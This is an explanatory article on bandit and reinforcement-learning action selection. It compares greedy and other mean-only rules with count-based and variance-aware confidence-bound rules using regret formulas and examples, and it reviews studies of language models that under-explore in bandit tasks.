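# Choosing actions by estimated mean or by mean and variance in bandits and reinforcement learning

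## The choice problem and three meanings of variance

A multi-armed bandit problem models repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser does not know. In each round, a learner picks one option, receives a partly random reward, and carries what it has learned into the next round. The pathologist William R. Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind. He objected to running a trial blindly while one drug was visibly doing better than another. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace the name to a two-levered machine that Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush used to study how people learn in the 1950s, when slot machines were called "one-armed bandits". Websites now use the same model to decide which headline, advertisement or price to show.

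The simplest way to choose is to pick the option with the highest average reward so far. A learner can also consider how noisy each option is and how reliable each average is. Whether this extra information helps depends first on which meaning of "variance" is intended, because the word can refer to three different quantities.

### Arms, gaps and regret

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic model. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of K options, called arms; T is the horizon. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the learner does not know, and each pull of the arm yields an independent draw from it. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. Slivkins keeps rewards between 0 and 1. On a news site, for instance, each candidate headline is an arm, each visitor is a round, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

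Write μ for an arm's mean reward and μ* for the highest mean among the arms. An arm's gap is Δ = μ* − μ, the amount the learner loses on average each time it pulls that arm instead of the best one. Regret is the total of these losses: the expected reward from pulling the best arm in all T rounds, minus the expected reward the learner actually collects. It breaks up exactly by arm:

R(T) = Σ Δₐ · E(Nₐ)

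where Nₐ is the number of times the learner pulls arm a and E denotes the expectation. The proof only regroups a sum. Every round belongs to exactly one arm, and a round spent on arm a costs Δₐ on average, so one can add up the losses arm by arm instead of round by round. If one of two arms is worse by 0.1 and the learner pulls it 200 times, the regret is 20.

This formula does not include reward variance. If the only goal is to minimize expected regret, an arm's noise is not in itself a reason to choose or avoid it. Noise matters because it makes the best arm slower to identify, which changes the pull counts. In an example from Lattimore and Szepesvári, after five pulls each, the left arm has paid 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10 dollars, and the right arm 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The averages are 4 and 2 dollars, but the standard error of the difference between them (its typical error, estimated from the scatter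 of the payoffs) is about 3.2 dollars, larger than the difference itself. With twenty pulls remaining, the first ten therefore give little evidence about which arm is better.

### Reward variance, estimate uncertainty, run-to-run variability

Reward variance, σ², measures how much a single arm's reward varies from one pull to the next. It is a property of the arm, so more data helps the learner estimate it but does not make the variance smaller.

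Estimate uncertainty is how far the learner's average may be from the arm's true mean. It reflects the learner's limited knowledge of the arm, so it shrinks with more data. For n independent pulls of an arm whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average has variance σ²/n and standard error σ/√n. After 100 pulls, the standard error is 0.05 for an arm with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.01 for an arm with a standard deviation of 0.1. Reducing the noisier arm's standard error to 0.01 would take 2,500 pulls, because cutting the error to a fifth requires 25 times the data.

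This link makes reward variance easy to confuse with uncertainty about the mean, but a learner may know the mean reward of a very noisy arm almost exactly from earlier experience. *Only Pay for What Is Uncertain* (2023) analyses this case for Thompson sampling, a rule that draws a plausible mean for each arm from the learner's beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw. The analysis separates the variance of the rewards from the variance of the learner's prior belief about the mean. As the prior variance goes to zero, the need to explore vanishes, however noisy the rewards are.

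Run-to-run variability is how much the learner's total result would differ if the same learner faced the same problem again with new random draws. Some of this is reward noise. Pulling one arm with σ = 0.5 for 10,000 rounds gives a total with a standard deviation of 50, even though the learner makes no decisions. The larger part can come from the decisions. Suppose a learner permanently settles on an arm with a gap of 0.1 in one run out of twenty, and loses almost nothing in the other nineteen. Over 10,000 rounds its expected regret is about 50, but the loss is near 1,000 in the bad run, and the standard deviation across runs is about 218. A learner that lost 50 in every run would have about the same expected regret.

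It therefore matters how an experiment scores a run. One can subtract from Tμ* either the rewards the learner received or the true means of the arms it pulled. Lattimore and Szepesvári call the second version pseudo-regret and think it is arguably the better measure of a learner's skill, because it filters out the luck of individual draws. They also warn that the variance of regret is a poor measure of risk, because the distribution tends to be highly skewed and variance penalizes unusually good runs as well as bad ones. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that rules tuned to minimize expected regret necessarily have a very heavy tail of bad runs.

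### What a rule uses

A mean-only rule ranks arms by estimated mean. The pure case is the greedy rule, which *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) defines as pulling, in each round, the arm with the highest average reward. Rules that add exploration on a fixed schedule, such as pulling a random arm every so often, also count as mean-only if the schedule does not depend on how uncertain each estimate is.

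A count-based rule uses the number of trials as well as the estimated mean. It allows more for uncertainty in an arm with 10 pulls than in an arm with 1,000. UCB1 is the standard example. It scores two arms with the same average and the same count identically, even if one has returned a reward of exactly 0.5 every time and the other has varied between 0 and 1. A variance-aware rule, such as UCB-V, would distinguish them because it also uses the measured variance of the rewards or the variance of the estimates.

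Much confusion comes from grouping count-based rules such as UCB1 with either the mean-only rules or the mean-and-variance rules. When UCB-V beats UCB1, the result measures the benefit of using the variance in addition to the counts. It is not evidence about a greedy learner, which ignores uncertainty.

The measured variance is also an estimate, and it can be misleading early on. A headline that gets no clicks from its first ten visitors has a measured variance of zero. A rule that used this value without correction would treat the estimated click rate as exact, so variance-aware rules need to allow for error in the variance itself.

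### One interval, two attitudes

A rule for choosing actions can account for uncertainty in an estimated mean by using a confidence interval, which is a range around the average built by a procedure that captures the true mean with a stated high probability. Slivkins uses an interval that extends √(2 ln T / n) on either side of the average. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a fixed number of pulls n, the true mean lies outside this interval with probability at most 2/T⁴. A slightly longer argument covers the case where the learner's own choices determine n.

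This radius depends only on the count, not on the arm's noise. With T = 10,000 and n = 100, it is about 0.43. That width suits an arm with a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible for rewards between 0 and 1. If the rewards were Gaussian with a known standard deviation of 0.1, a radius of about 0.09 would give the same level of confidence. A variance-aware rule could improve on the first radius by reducing this difference.

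The top of the interval is the upper confidence bound, and the bottom is the lower confidence bound. Optimism means choosing the arm with the highest upper bound. An arm's upper bound can be high because its average is high or because the learner knows little about it. Slivkins argues that either is a good reason to pull the arm, because the learner gains reward if the arm is good, and otherwise the interval shrinks and its upper bound falls. Pessimism means choosing the arm with the highest lower bound, which favors arms the learner knows more about. It suits someone who cannot collect more data and would have to live with an error.

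The table scores two arms, each after 100 trials. Arm A has an average of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and arm B has an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance-aware scores add two standard errors to each arm's average or subtract them from it. The count-based score adds 0.10 to both averages.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only | 0.48 | 0.50 | B |
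| Count-based, optimistic | 0.58 | 0.60 | B |
| Variance-aware, optimistic | 0.58 | 0.52 | A |
| Variance-aware, pessimistic | 0.38 | 0.48 | B |

The optimistic variance-aware learner picks A because A's mean could plausibly be well above B's, not because it values noise. If A's average stays at 0.48, its upper bound falls to 0.52 after about 625 trials and the learner goes back to B. The pessimistic learner penalizes A for uncertainty about its mean rather than for noise itself. If A's average is 0.52, the pessimist still prefers B, by 0.48 to 0.42, but with enough trials the penalty shrinks until it prefers A. A chooser who dislikes noise for its own sake has a different objective, and its penalty for noise remains however much data it has.

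### The least exploration a good learner can do

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a floor under regret. It applies to consistent rules, meaning rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem in the class under study. The condition excludes trivial winners such as "always pull arm 1", which has zero regret when arm 1 happens to be best and ruinous regret otherwise. As Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, state the result, the regret of a consistent rule, divided by ln T, is in the long run at least

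Σ Δₐ / KL(a, *)

summed over the suboptimal arms. KL(a, *) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the reward distribution of arm a and that of the best arm: roughly, how much evidence each pull of a provides, on average, that its rewards are not coming from the better distribution.

The logarithm arises because the learner must rule out that arm a is as good as the best arm, or slightly better, before it can stop pulling a. After n pulls, the chance that the learner is still wrong about a is about e^(−n·KL). If it is wrong, it can lose an amount proportional to T. Keeping the expected loss small therefore requires an error probability of around 1/T, which takes about ln T / KL pulls.

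For Gaussian rewards with a known common variance σ², the divergence is Δ²/(2σ²). *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) gives the resulting number of pulls, (2σ²/Δ²) ln T for each suboptimal arm. Each pull costs Δ, so the regret per suboptimal arm is

(2σ²/Δ) ln T.

With a gap of 0.1, a horizon of 10,000 (ln T is about 9.2) and σ = 0.5, the formula gives about 460 pulls of the inferior arm and a regret of 46. With σ = 0.1, it gives about 18 pulls and a regret below 2. The theorem describes the limit of large T, so these figures are rough magnitudes, not guarantees at 10,000 rounds, but the 25-fold difference is the basic reason to pay attention to variance.

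A learner gets this benefit only if its rule reflects the true noise level. Ren and Zhang study an optimistic rule that adds a bonus of σ√(2 ln T / n) to each arm's average, with σ fixed in advance. They prove that its regret matches the Lai-Robbins lower bound to leading order when σ is correct. The guarantee still holds if the rewards are less noisy, but it does not improve, because the learner keeps returning to an inferior arm until the bonus shrinks to about the size of the gap. That takes (2σ²/Δ²) ln T pulls, where σ is the preset value, not the true one. A learner that presets σ to 0.5 for an arm whose true standard deviation is 0.1 makes about 460 pulls when 18 would be enough. Setting σ too low is more dangerous, because a few unlucky draws can then keep the learner from pulling the best arm for a very long time.

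Assuming Gaussian rewards with known variance somewhat overstates the effect of variance on regret. For rewards between 0 and 1 whose variance the learner does not know, *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022) starts from a lower bound by Honda and Takemura and approximates the regret from each suboptimal arm as ln T times 2σ²/Δ + ½ ln(1 + σ²/Δ) + 1, where σ² is that arm's own variance. At a gap Δ of 0.1, this multiplier is about 6.6 for σ = 0.5 and 1.25 for σ = 0.1, so a 25-fold difference in variance changes the regret only about fivefold. The constant term remains even when the variance is zero, because an arm that has given the same modest reward every time might still give a reward of 1 on rare occasions, and the learner has to keep checking.

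The lower bound on regret also grows without limit as the gap Δ shrinks, but playing an arm for T rounds adds at most ΔT to the regret. For a fixed horizon, the hardest gap is roughly where these two expressions are equal, Δ = σ√(2 ln T / T), which gives a regret of about σ√(2T ln T). Lower noise therefore reduces worst-case regret in proportion to σ, and regret at a fixed gap in proportion to σ².

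### When choices have consequences

In a bandit problem, pulling an arm changes what the learner knows, but the arms' reward distributions stay the same. A Markov decision process adds states, so actions can also affect later rewards. The state might be a patient's condition or a position on a board. Each action yields a reward and moves the learner to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A bandit is the special case with a single state. In an episodic Markov decision process, the learner takes H steps and then starts again.

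In reinforcement learning, an action can also affect later rewards, so the learner must estimate the action's value, which is the expected sum of its immediate reward and all later rewards in the episode. The next state is a second source of randomness. Suppose an action always gives a reward of zero, then leads with equal probability to a state with value 10 or a state with value 0. Its immediate reward has no variance, but the value of the next state has a standard deviation of 5. A learner that measured only the noise in immediate rewards would treat the action as perfectly predictable.

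## Choosing by estimated mean alone

The greedy rule, epsilon-greedy and explore-then-commit all rank arms by estimated mean. They differ in how they sample arms that currently look worse. Greedy never does so deliberately, epsilon-greedy does so at random, and explore-then-commit does so only at the start. Most published results compare these mean-only rules with count-based rules or Thompson sampling, so they do not show what using measured variance would add.

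### Three rules and their tuning

Under the greedy rule, the learner pulls every arm once and then always pulls the arm with the highest average reward. The rule has nothing to tune and requires no knowledge of the horizon, the gaps or the noise level. Its weakness is that an arm's average changes only when the learner pulls that arm.

Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.8, and otherwise give 0. A greedy learner tries each once. With probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, the better arm gives 0 and the other gives 1. The better arm's average is then 0, while the other arm's average always stays above 0 because it includes that first success, so the learner never returns to the better arm. Each later round then adds 0.1 to regret, so expected regret grows by at least 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008 per round, or about 80 over 10,000 rounds. The true figure is higher, because the learner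 can also permanently stop choosing the better arm when both arms give 1 at first and the better arm gives 0 soon afterwards.

When a learner that chooses by estimated mean alone overrates a poor arm, it keeps pulling that arm, and the estimate drifts down until another arm's is higher. But it doesn't correct an underestimate of the best arm in the same way, because it stops pulling that arm and so stops collecting the data that would reveal the mistake.

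*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a version of the example with means of 0.9 and 0.1. The same accident then has a probability of only 0.01, but it adds 0.8 to the regret in each later round, so the expected regret is again at least 0.008 a round. The regret varies much more across runs, however. Over 10,000 rounds, the accident adds about 8,000 to the regret in 1% of runs, compared with about 1,000 in 8% of runs when the means are 0.9 and 0.8. The standard deviations are about 800 and 270, respectively.

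More trials at the start make lock-in rarer but do not eliminate it. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) cites earlier proofs that greedy gets stuck with substantial probability even after many initial samples, then examines whether a little foresight would help. In its model, a stream of self-interested users shares two arms with rewards of 0 or 1. Each user sees all earlier results, makes a fixed number of consecutive choices, and plans them optimally under a common prior, so she may try an unfamiliar arm early to benefit from it later in her turn. The users as a group still give up on the better arm with positive probability, however long the turns are, and regret averaged over the prior grows linearly. The model includes a cost for each pull, usually tiny, so that users do not explore when they have nothing to gain.

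In each round, epsilon-greedy pulls a random arm with probability ε and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average. The learner keeps sampling every arm, so no arm stays underrated for ever, but with a fixed ε it also keeps exploring after it no longer needs the data. With ε = 0.1 and the arms that give a reward with probability 0.9 and 0.8, random exploration sends one round in twenty to the worse arm. The expected loss from this is 0.005 per round, compared with 0.008 for greedy, so the total loss still grows linearly in T.

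A designer can avoid this by letting ε fall over time, for example as c/t in round t. The number of random pulls is then of order c ln T, so exploration adds only logarithmic regret. By round t, each of the K arms has had roughly (c/K) ln t random pulls, and the chance that the averages are still in the wrong order is at most about t^(−cΔ²/(4Kσ²)). If c is larger than 4Kσ²/Δ², the expected number of these mistakes stays bounded. If c is much too small, they become rare so slowly that regret grows as a power of T. A safe value of c therefore depends on the smallest gap and the noise, which are both unknown to the learner.

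Explore-then-commit pulls each arm m times, compares the averages once, and pulls the winner in every remaining round. With two Gaussian arms of standard deviation σ, the difference between the averages has variance 2σ²/m, and the chance of choosing the wrong arm is at most exp(−mΔ²/(4σ²)). This gives

R(T) ≤ mΔ + TΔ · exp(−mΔ²/(4σ²)).

Here mΔ is the regret from exploring, and the rest is the expected regret from committing to the wrong arm. The total is smallest at m = (4σ²/Δ²) ln(TΔ²/(4σ²)). For Δ = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and T = 10,000, this gives about 460 pulls per arm and a bound of 56. Reducing σ to 0.1 gives about 31 pulls per arm and a bound below 4. A designer who kept m at 460 in the low-noise problem would incur a regret of 46, nearly all of it unnecessary. Variance therefore matters for this mean-only rule too, but only through m, which the designer fixes in advance.

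A designer who does not know the gap Δ can set m in proportion to T^(2/3), but the worst-case regret then grows as T^(2/3), faster than the roughly √T that better rules achieve. Even when the gap and the noise level σ are known, the leading term of the regret bound is (4σ²/Δ) ln T, twice the Lai-Robbins lower bound. No explore-then-commit rule reaches that lower bound with two Gaussian arms. *Be Greedy* describes the need to know problem parameters as a barrier to using epsilon-greedy or explore-then-commit in practice.

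| Rule | Regret over T rounds | Knowledge needed for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Linear, unless the problem has a helpful structure | None |
| Epsilon-greedy, fixed ε | Linear | None, beyond picking ε |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = c/t | Logarithmic if c is large enough | Smallest gap, noise level |
| Explore-then-commit, m tuned to the gap | Logarithmic | Gap, noise level, horizon |
| Explore-then-commit, m tuned to the worst case | Order T^(2/3) | Horizon |

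### Self-identifiability and decoys

In the lock-in example, pulling one arm reveals nothing about the other. Many problems have structure that links the arms. For instance, a seller who knows demand at one price can infer something about demand at nearby prices. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) determine exactly when greedy succeeds for any finite structure.

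In this model, the learner knows a finite set F of candidate reward functions. Each function assigns every arm a mean between 0 and 1, and the true function f* belongs to F. Rewards have Gaussian noise with variance 1. After some warm-up data, the greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the function in F with the best least-squares fit to all the data so far and pulls the arm with the highest mean under that function.

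A suboptimal arm is self-identifiable if knowing its mean is enough to tell that it is suboptimal, meaning that every function in F that gives the arm its true mean also gives some other arm a higher mean. A problem is self-identifiable if all its suboptimal arms are. A decoy is a function in F that agrees with f* on a suboptimal arm but makes that arm the best. A problem is self-identifiable exactly when f* has no decoy.

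For example, let F contain every pair of means that are multiples of 0.1, and let the true pair be (0.9, 0.8). The pair (0.7, 0.8) is a decoy, because it gives the second arm its true mean and makes that arm the best. If the learner also knew that the two means add up to 1.7, there would be no decoy, since a mean of 0.8 for the second arm would imply 0.9 for the first.

The main theorem uses a quantity Γ(f), the smallest nonzero difference, on any arm, between f and another function in F. With K arms and T₀ rounds of warm-up data, Slivkins and colleagues prove the following:

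- If the problem is self-identifiable, greedy's expected regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ(f*))² · O(log t), whatever the warm-up data.
- If f* has a decoy and the warm-up consists of one sample per arm, then with some probability p > 0 greedy pulls the decoy arm in every later round. This probability is at least e^(−O(K/Γ²)), where Γ belongs to the decoy. Expected regret is therefore at least p times the decoy arm's gap in each round.

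The proof that greedy gets stuck relies on two independent unlucky events. In the first, the single warm-up sample from each arm other than the decoy arm falls within Γ/2 of the value that the decoy function gives that arm. In the second, the running average of the decoy arm stays within Γ/2 of its true mean forever. If both happen, the decoy function fits the data best in every round, so the learner keeps pulling the decoy arm and never gets new data on the others. In the example with means (0.9, 0.8), the first event requires the sample from the better arm to fall between 0.65 and 0.75, which has a probability of about 4%.

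The condition on the running average is much stricter than necessary, so the lower bound on p is tiny. In the same example, K/Γ² is already 200. The theorem proves that greedy can get stuck but gives little idea of how often it will. In the lock-in example with rewards of 0 or 1, the chance of getting stuck was at least 8%.

The proof for self-identifiable problems considers a suboptimal arm that greedy has pulled on the order of K/Γ² times, up to logarithmic factors. The arm's average reward is then accurate enough to identify its true mean among the candidate values. Any function that gives the arm a different mean fits the data worse than f* does, so greedy's best-fitting function must give it the true mean. By self-identifiability, that function ranks another arm higher, so greedy stops pulling the suboptimal one.

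Slivkins and colleagues consider any rule that stops pulling an arm once the data establish, with high confidence, the arm's mean and that the arm is suboptimal. In a self-identifiable problem, pulling a suboptimal arm often enough establishes both, so every such rule has sublinear regret, as greedy does. Greedy succeeds there because the problem is easy, not because skipping exploration is a good strategy. Sublinear regret is also a weak guarantee, and a count-based rule might still have much lower regret.

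Decoys are the norm in several standard bandit models. In a linear bandit, each arm is a known vector, and its mean reward is its inner product with an unknown vector θ. Suppose θ = (0.6, 0.2) and the arms are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The best arm is (1, 1), with a mean of 0.8, while (1, −1) has a mean of 0.4. The vector (0.2, −0.2) also gives (1, −1) a mean of 0.4 but makes it the best arm, so it is a decoy. A learner that pulls only (1, −1) learns the difference between the two coordinates of θ but nothing about their sum. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost all linear bandits, almost all bandits in which similar arms have similar means, and almost all bandits whose mean reward is a polynomial in the arm.

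### When contexts do the exploring

Greedy does better when the circumstances of each choice vary enough to produce informative data without deliberate exploration. In a linear contextual bandit, each arm has a feature vector that changes from round to round, and the arm's expected reward is the inner product of that vector with a fixed, unknown vector θ. On a news site, the features might describe how well an article matches the current visitor.

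Slivkins and colleagues prove that such a problem is self-identifiable if each arm's possible feature vectors span the whole space and vary independently across arms. The vectors of the arms the learner pulls then also span the space under any policy, so their mean rewards determine θ. Even small variations around one typical context are enough.

*Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) reviews two earlier results on how fast greedy learns in this setting. Kannan and colleagues added a small random perturbation to each feature vector and proved that greedy's regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, the best possible worst-case rate. Bastani and colleagues proved logarithmic regret in a model where each arm has its own θ. They assumed that contexts are roughly symmetric around zero, so that each arm is better than any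 other in a constant fraction of rounds.

Raghavan and colleagues compare a greedy algorithm that updates its estimates in small batches with every other algorithm on the same problem, averaging regret over a prior for θ. With perturbed contexts, greedy matches the best possible regret up to a power of ln T. Their proof shows that greedy's data can be used to simulate any other algorithm at a slower pace. After t rounds, greedy has at least as much information as the other algorithm had after t/Y rounds, for some slowdown factor Y. Using uncertainty can therefore improve the growth rate of regret very little here, although constants can still matter and the guarantee weakens as the perturbations shrink.

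Regret also depends on how the perturbations relate across arms. If they are independent and there are few arms, greedy's regret is at most about T^(1/3). If all arms share the same perturbation, every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least about √T.

The variation must also cover every feature that affects reward. Suppose one arm has a fixed feature vector that includes a feature no other arm shares. The learner then can't estimate that feature's value from data on the other arms. If greedy starts with a low estimate of the value, it never pulls the arm again, and the lock-in problem returns. Slivkins and colleagues construct decoys of this kind. They also find that decoys are common, even with varied contexts, when the learner assumes only that similar contexts have similar rewards, because it can then infer little about one region from data on distant ones.

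Opinions differ on how often real problems have enough variation. *Be Greedy* leaves out contextual problems because it considers the assumption of enough variation unrealistic in many practical settings. But it also cites a large empirical study by Bietti and colleagues in which the greedy algorithm came a very close second among contextual algorithms.

### Many good arms

Greedy is also less likely to fail when many arms are near-optimal. If twenty arms each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the chance that all of them give 0 on the first pull is 10⁻²⁰. Greedy may start on a mediocre arm whose first reward was high by chance, but that arm's average falls as the learner pulls it, and the learner switches to another arm with a high average. It settles on an arm only when that arm's average stays high, so it is likely to settle on one close to the best.

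*Be Greedy* turns this into a bound. For rewards with noise of at most unit scale, means between 0 and 1, and any ε > 0,

R(T) ≤ T · exp(−Nε²/2) + 3εT + 6K/ε + Σ Δₐ,

where N is the number of arms whose means are within ε of the best. The exponential term covers the chance that all N arms look bad at once. The term 3εT allows for settling on an arm that is merely good, 6K/ε pays for discarding poor arms, and the sum of the gaps pays for the initial pulls. If N does not grow with T, the bound is linear in T, as the lock-in example requires.

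Suppose there is a huge supply of arms with means spread evenly between 0 and 1. The learner draws a random sample of about T^(3/5)(ln T)^(2/5) arms and runs greedy on those. Its regret is then at most of order T^(4/5)(ln T)^(1/5), which is sublinear but above the best possible rate. For T = 10,000, the sample is about 610 arms, and the bound with its constants included is above 10,000, which is more than the maximum possible regret. The evidence for greedy at ordinary horizons therefore comes from simulations, in which it does better than a count-based UCB rule when there are many arms and the horizon is short, but worse when the horizon is long.

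### Decisions driven by outside inputs

Exploration is also unnecessary when the learner can work out what every other action would have earned. A shop that observes daily demand can calculate the profit it would have made from any order size, because demand does not depend on how much it ordered. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies Markov decision processes of this type. The state has an internal part, such as the stock level, and an external part, such as demand or prices. The learner knows how its actions change the internal part and how to compute the reward. Only the behavior of the external part is unknown, and the learner's actions cannot affect it.

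With a single step and no internal state, the learner can compute the reward of all A actions after every round, and the greedy learner chooses the action with the best average so far. Its expected loss in round k is at most σ√(2 ln A/(k − 1)), so its total expected loss over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T. The bound is proportional to the noise level σ, which the learner never measures. An action cannot stay underrated, because every round adds a reward to its average, whichever action the learner takes.

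Liang and colleagues analyse a learner that estimates the probabilities of the external process and follows the policy that would be optimal if those estimates were exact. Over n episodes of H steps with X external states, its regret is at most of order H²X√n, up to logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the number of internal states or actions. In a test with five internal states, five external states, three actions and 250 episodes of five steps, this learner had lower regret than a version that added optimism. When every action yields the same information about the unknown part, optimism can raise regret without helping the learner learn faster.

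The guarantee depends on what the learner knows and observes. Liang and colleagues prove that every purely exploitative algorithm has linear regret on some decision process with an unknown transition rule or an unknown reward function. The unknown-reward case includes ordinary bandits, which are processes with one state and one step, so lock-in applies. They conclude that pure exploitation requires the exogenous structure, but this is a worst-case claim. Pure exploitation can still work in particular problems outside this class, as the results on varied contexts show. A problem may also appear to qualify for the guarantee when it does not. For example, a shop that sells out learns only that demand was at least as large as its stock, so its order size affects what it learns.

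### Language models as bandit players

Researchers have also tested large language models on bandit problems presented as text. The prompt describes the arms and the rewards so far, and the model names the arm to pull next. Many models commit to one arm early, even though no one programmed them to follow the greedy rule.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 64 bandit problems of 50 rounds each. With 10 arms, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average and the larger two tried 65%. When they didn't write out their reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 arms, the largest models tried 45%. Most of them stopped trying new arms after about ten rounds. The greedy rule explores more than this because it pulls every arm once.

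Early commitment had different causes in different models. When one arm appeared repeatedly in the history, the smallest model chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, regardless of its rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time and tended to choose the arm with the best results so far. Schmied and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning was correct in 87% of cases, but the models still took the greedy action in roughly 60% of those cases. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning increased exploration, though the resulting strategies remained suboptimal.

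Lock-in is easiest to see by comparing outcomes across individual runs. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents chose which of two peers should handle a task in each of 50 rounds, over 30 runs. In most runs, the agents ended up giving nearly all tasks to one peer, and in many of those runs it was the worse one. A UCB rule on the same task kept trying both peers for a while and then mostly chose the better one.

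*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) compares a language model with standard rules on a 500-round problem with rewards of 0 or 1. The language model is Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, run at several temperatures. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. The results average 20 runs for the language model and 1,000 for the standard rules.

| Method | Regret | Runs that never chose the best arm in the second half |
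|---|---|---|
| UCB (count-based) | 17.6 | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0% |
| Greedy | 48.5 | 47% |
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90.0 | 90% |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 86.9 | 85% |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0% |
| Llama with DORA | 28.7 | 0% |

At temperature 0, the model chose the best arm in exactly 10% of rounds, which fits two runs that never left the best arm and eighteen that never tried it. A temperature of 1.5 prevented this, but the model gave more invalid answers and chose the best arm less consistently later. DORA asks the model for a list of different actions and samples from it, with less randomness as the run goes on, which resembles epsilon-greedy with a falling ε. It brought regret close to that of Thompson sampling.

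Other experiments suggest that early commitment is common but not universal. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple explore-then-exploit strategies beat the models on every task at every budget. In a search for the highest point of a landscape, one model often spent most of its tries around the first local peak it found. *TextBandit* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89% of the time, compared with 38% for the larger Qwen3-8B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. In pilot runs for *Semantic Bandits* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters explored too little, whereas Qwen3-14B behaved much like Qwen3-32B. Most of these models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so their results are weak evidence about how those systems would choose.

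Training can improve a model's average result while making its worst runs more common. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits, using either reinforcement learning or worked examples of UCB. The trained models had about the same average regret as UCB and Thompson sampling, including on horizons six times as long as the 50 rounds used in reinforcement learning. But they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon the best arm early and never return to it. Some models rewarded for copying UCB outperformed it on average by giving up on an arm after a few poor rewards. The prompts listed each arm's average reward and number of pulls but not the variance of its rewards, so the models had enough information for a count-based rule but not a variance-aware one.

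## Upper confidence bounds that measure each action's variance

UCB1 needs only each arm's average reward and number of pulls, which is the information in those prompts. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) introduced this count-based rule and two variants that also measure each arm's variance. UCB-V followed five years later, with a proof of when measuring the variance helps. Nearly all the published guarantees compare variance-aware rules with count-based ones, not with greedy learners.

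### UCB1 and the reward range

For rewards between 0 and b, a UCB1 learner pulls every arm once. In each later round t, it pulls the arm with the highest value of

average + b√(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm. For b = 1, the bonus is the count-based confidence radius from the first section, with the current round t in place of T. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the rewards.

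In the regret proof, a suboptimal arm can have the highest score only if its average or the best arm's average is wrong by more than that arm's bonus, or if the suboptimal arm's bonus is more than half its gap Δ. Errors that large are so rare that they account for only a constant number of pulls over all rounds. The suboptimal arm's bonus falls to half the gap once its number of pulls n reaches 8b² ln T / Δ². Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes at most 8b² ln T / Δ, plus a constant.

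The range b must cover every reward that could occur, however rare. If a shop's orders nearly always come to between 10 and 12 dollars but could reach 100 dollars, b must still be set to 100. Doubling b doubles the bonus and quadruples the number of pulls needed to shrink it to a given size. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments*, point out that UCB1's actual regret grows as b², as does the proven bound. They add that b is usually a guess and may be far too large. Izri, Groz and Maniu (2026), in *UCB-min*, report nearly linear regret when b is set too large.

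### UCB1-Normal and UCB1-Tuned

UCB1-Normal is for Gaussian rewards with unknown means and variances. The learner first pulls any arm that has been pulled fewer than about 8 ln t times. If there is none, it gives each arm a bonus of about 4S√(ln t / n), where S is the standard deviation of the arm's rewards so far. Each suboptimal arm contributes (256σ²/Δ + 8Δ) ln T to the leading part of the regret bound.

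The range b no longer appears because, under the Gaussian assumption, an arm's mean and variance determine the chance of any unusually large reward. The guarantee is weak, however. Its constant, 256, is 128 times the 2 in the Lai-Robbins bound for Gaussian rewards with known variance, and its proof relies on two tail bounds that Auer and colleagues could verify only numerically. It also doesn't cover clicks or other rewards that are far from Gaussian.

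UCB1-Tuned is for rewards between 0 and 1. Its bonus is

√( (ln t / n) · min{ 1/4, V + √(2 ln t / n) } ),

where V is the arm's measured variance. The inner square root allows for error in V, and 1/4 is the largest variance that such rewards can have. Auer and colleagues found that this rule did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

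Some of that improvement comes from a smaller multiplier rather than from measuring variance. When the cap of 1/4 applies, the UCB1-Tuned bonus is √(ln t / (4n)), about 2.8 times smaller than UCB1's, so a UCB1-Tuned learner explores much less even when every arm is as noisy as possible. An experiment that compares the two rules as published can't separate the effect of the multiplier from that of the variance estimate.

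### UCB-V and the empirical Bernstein inequality

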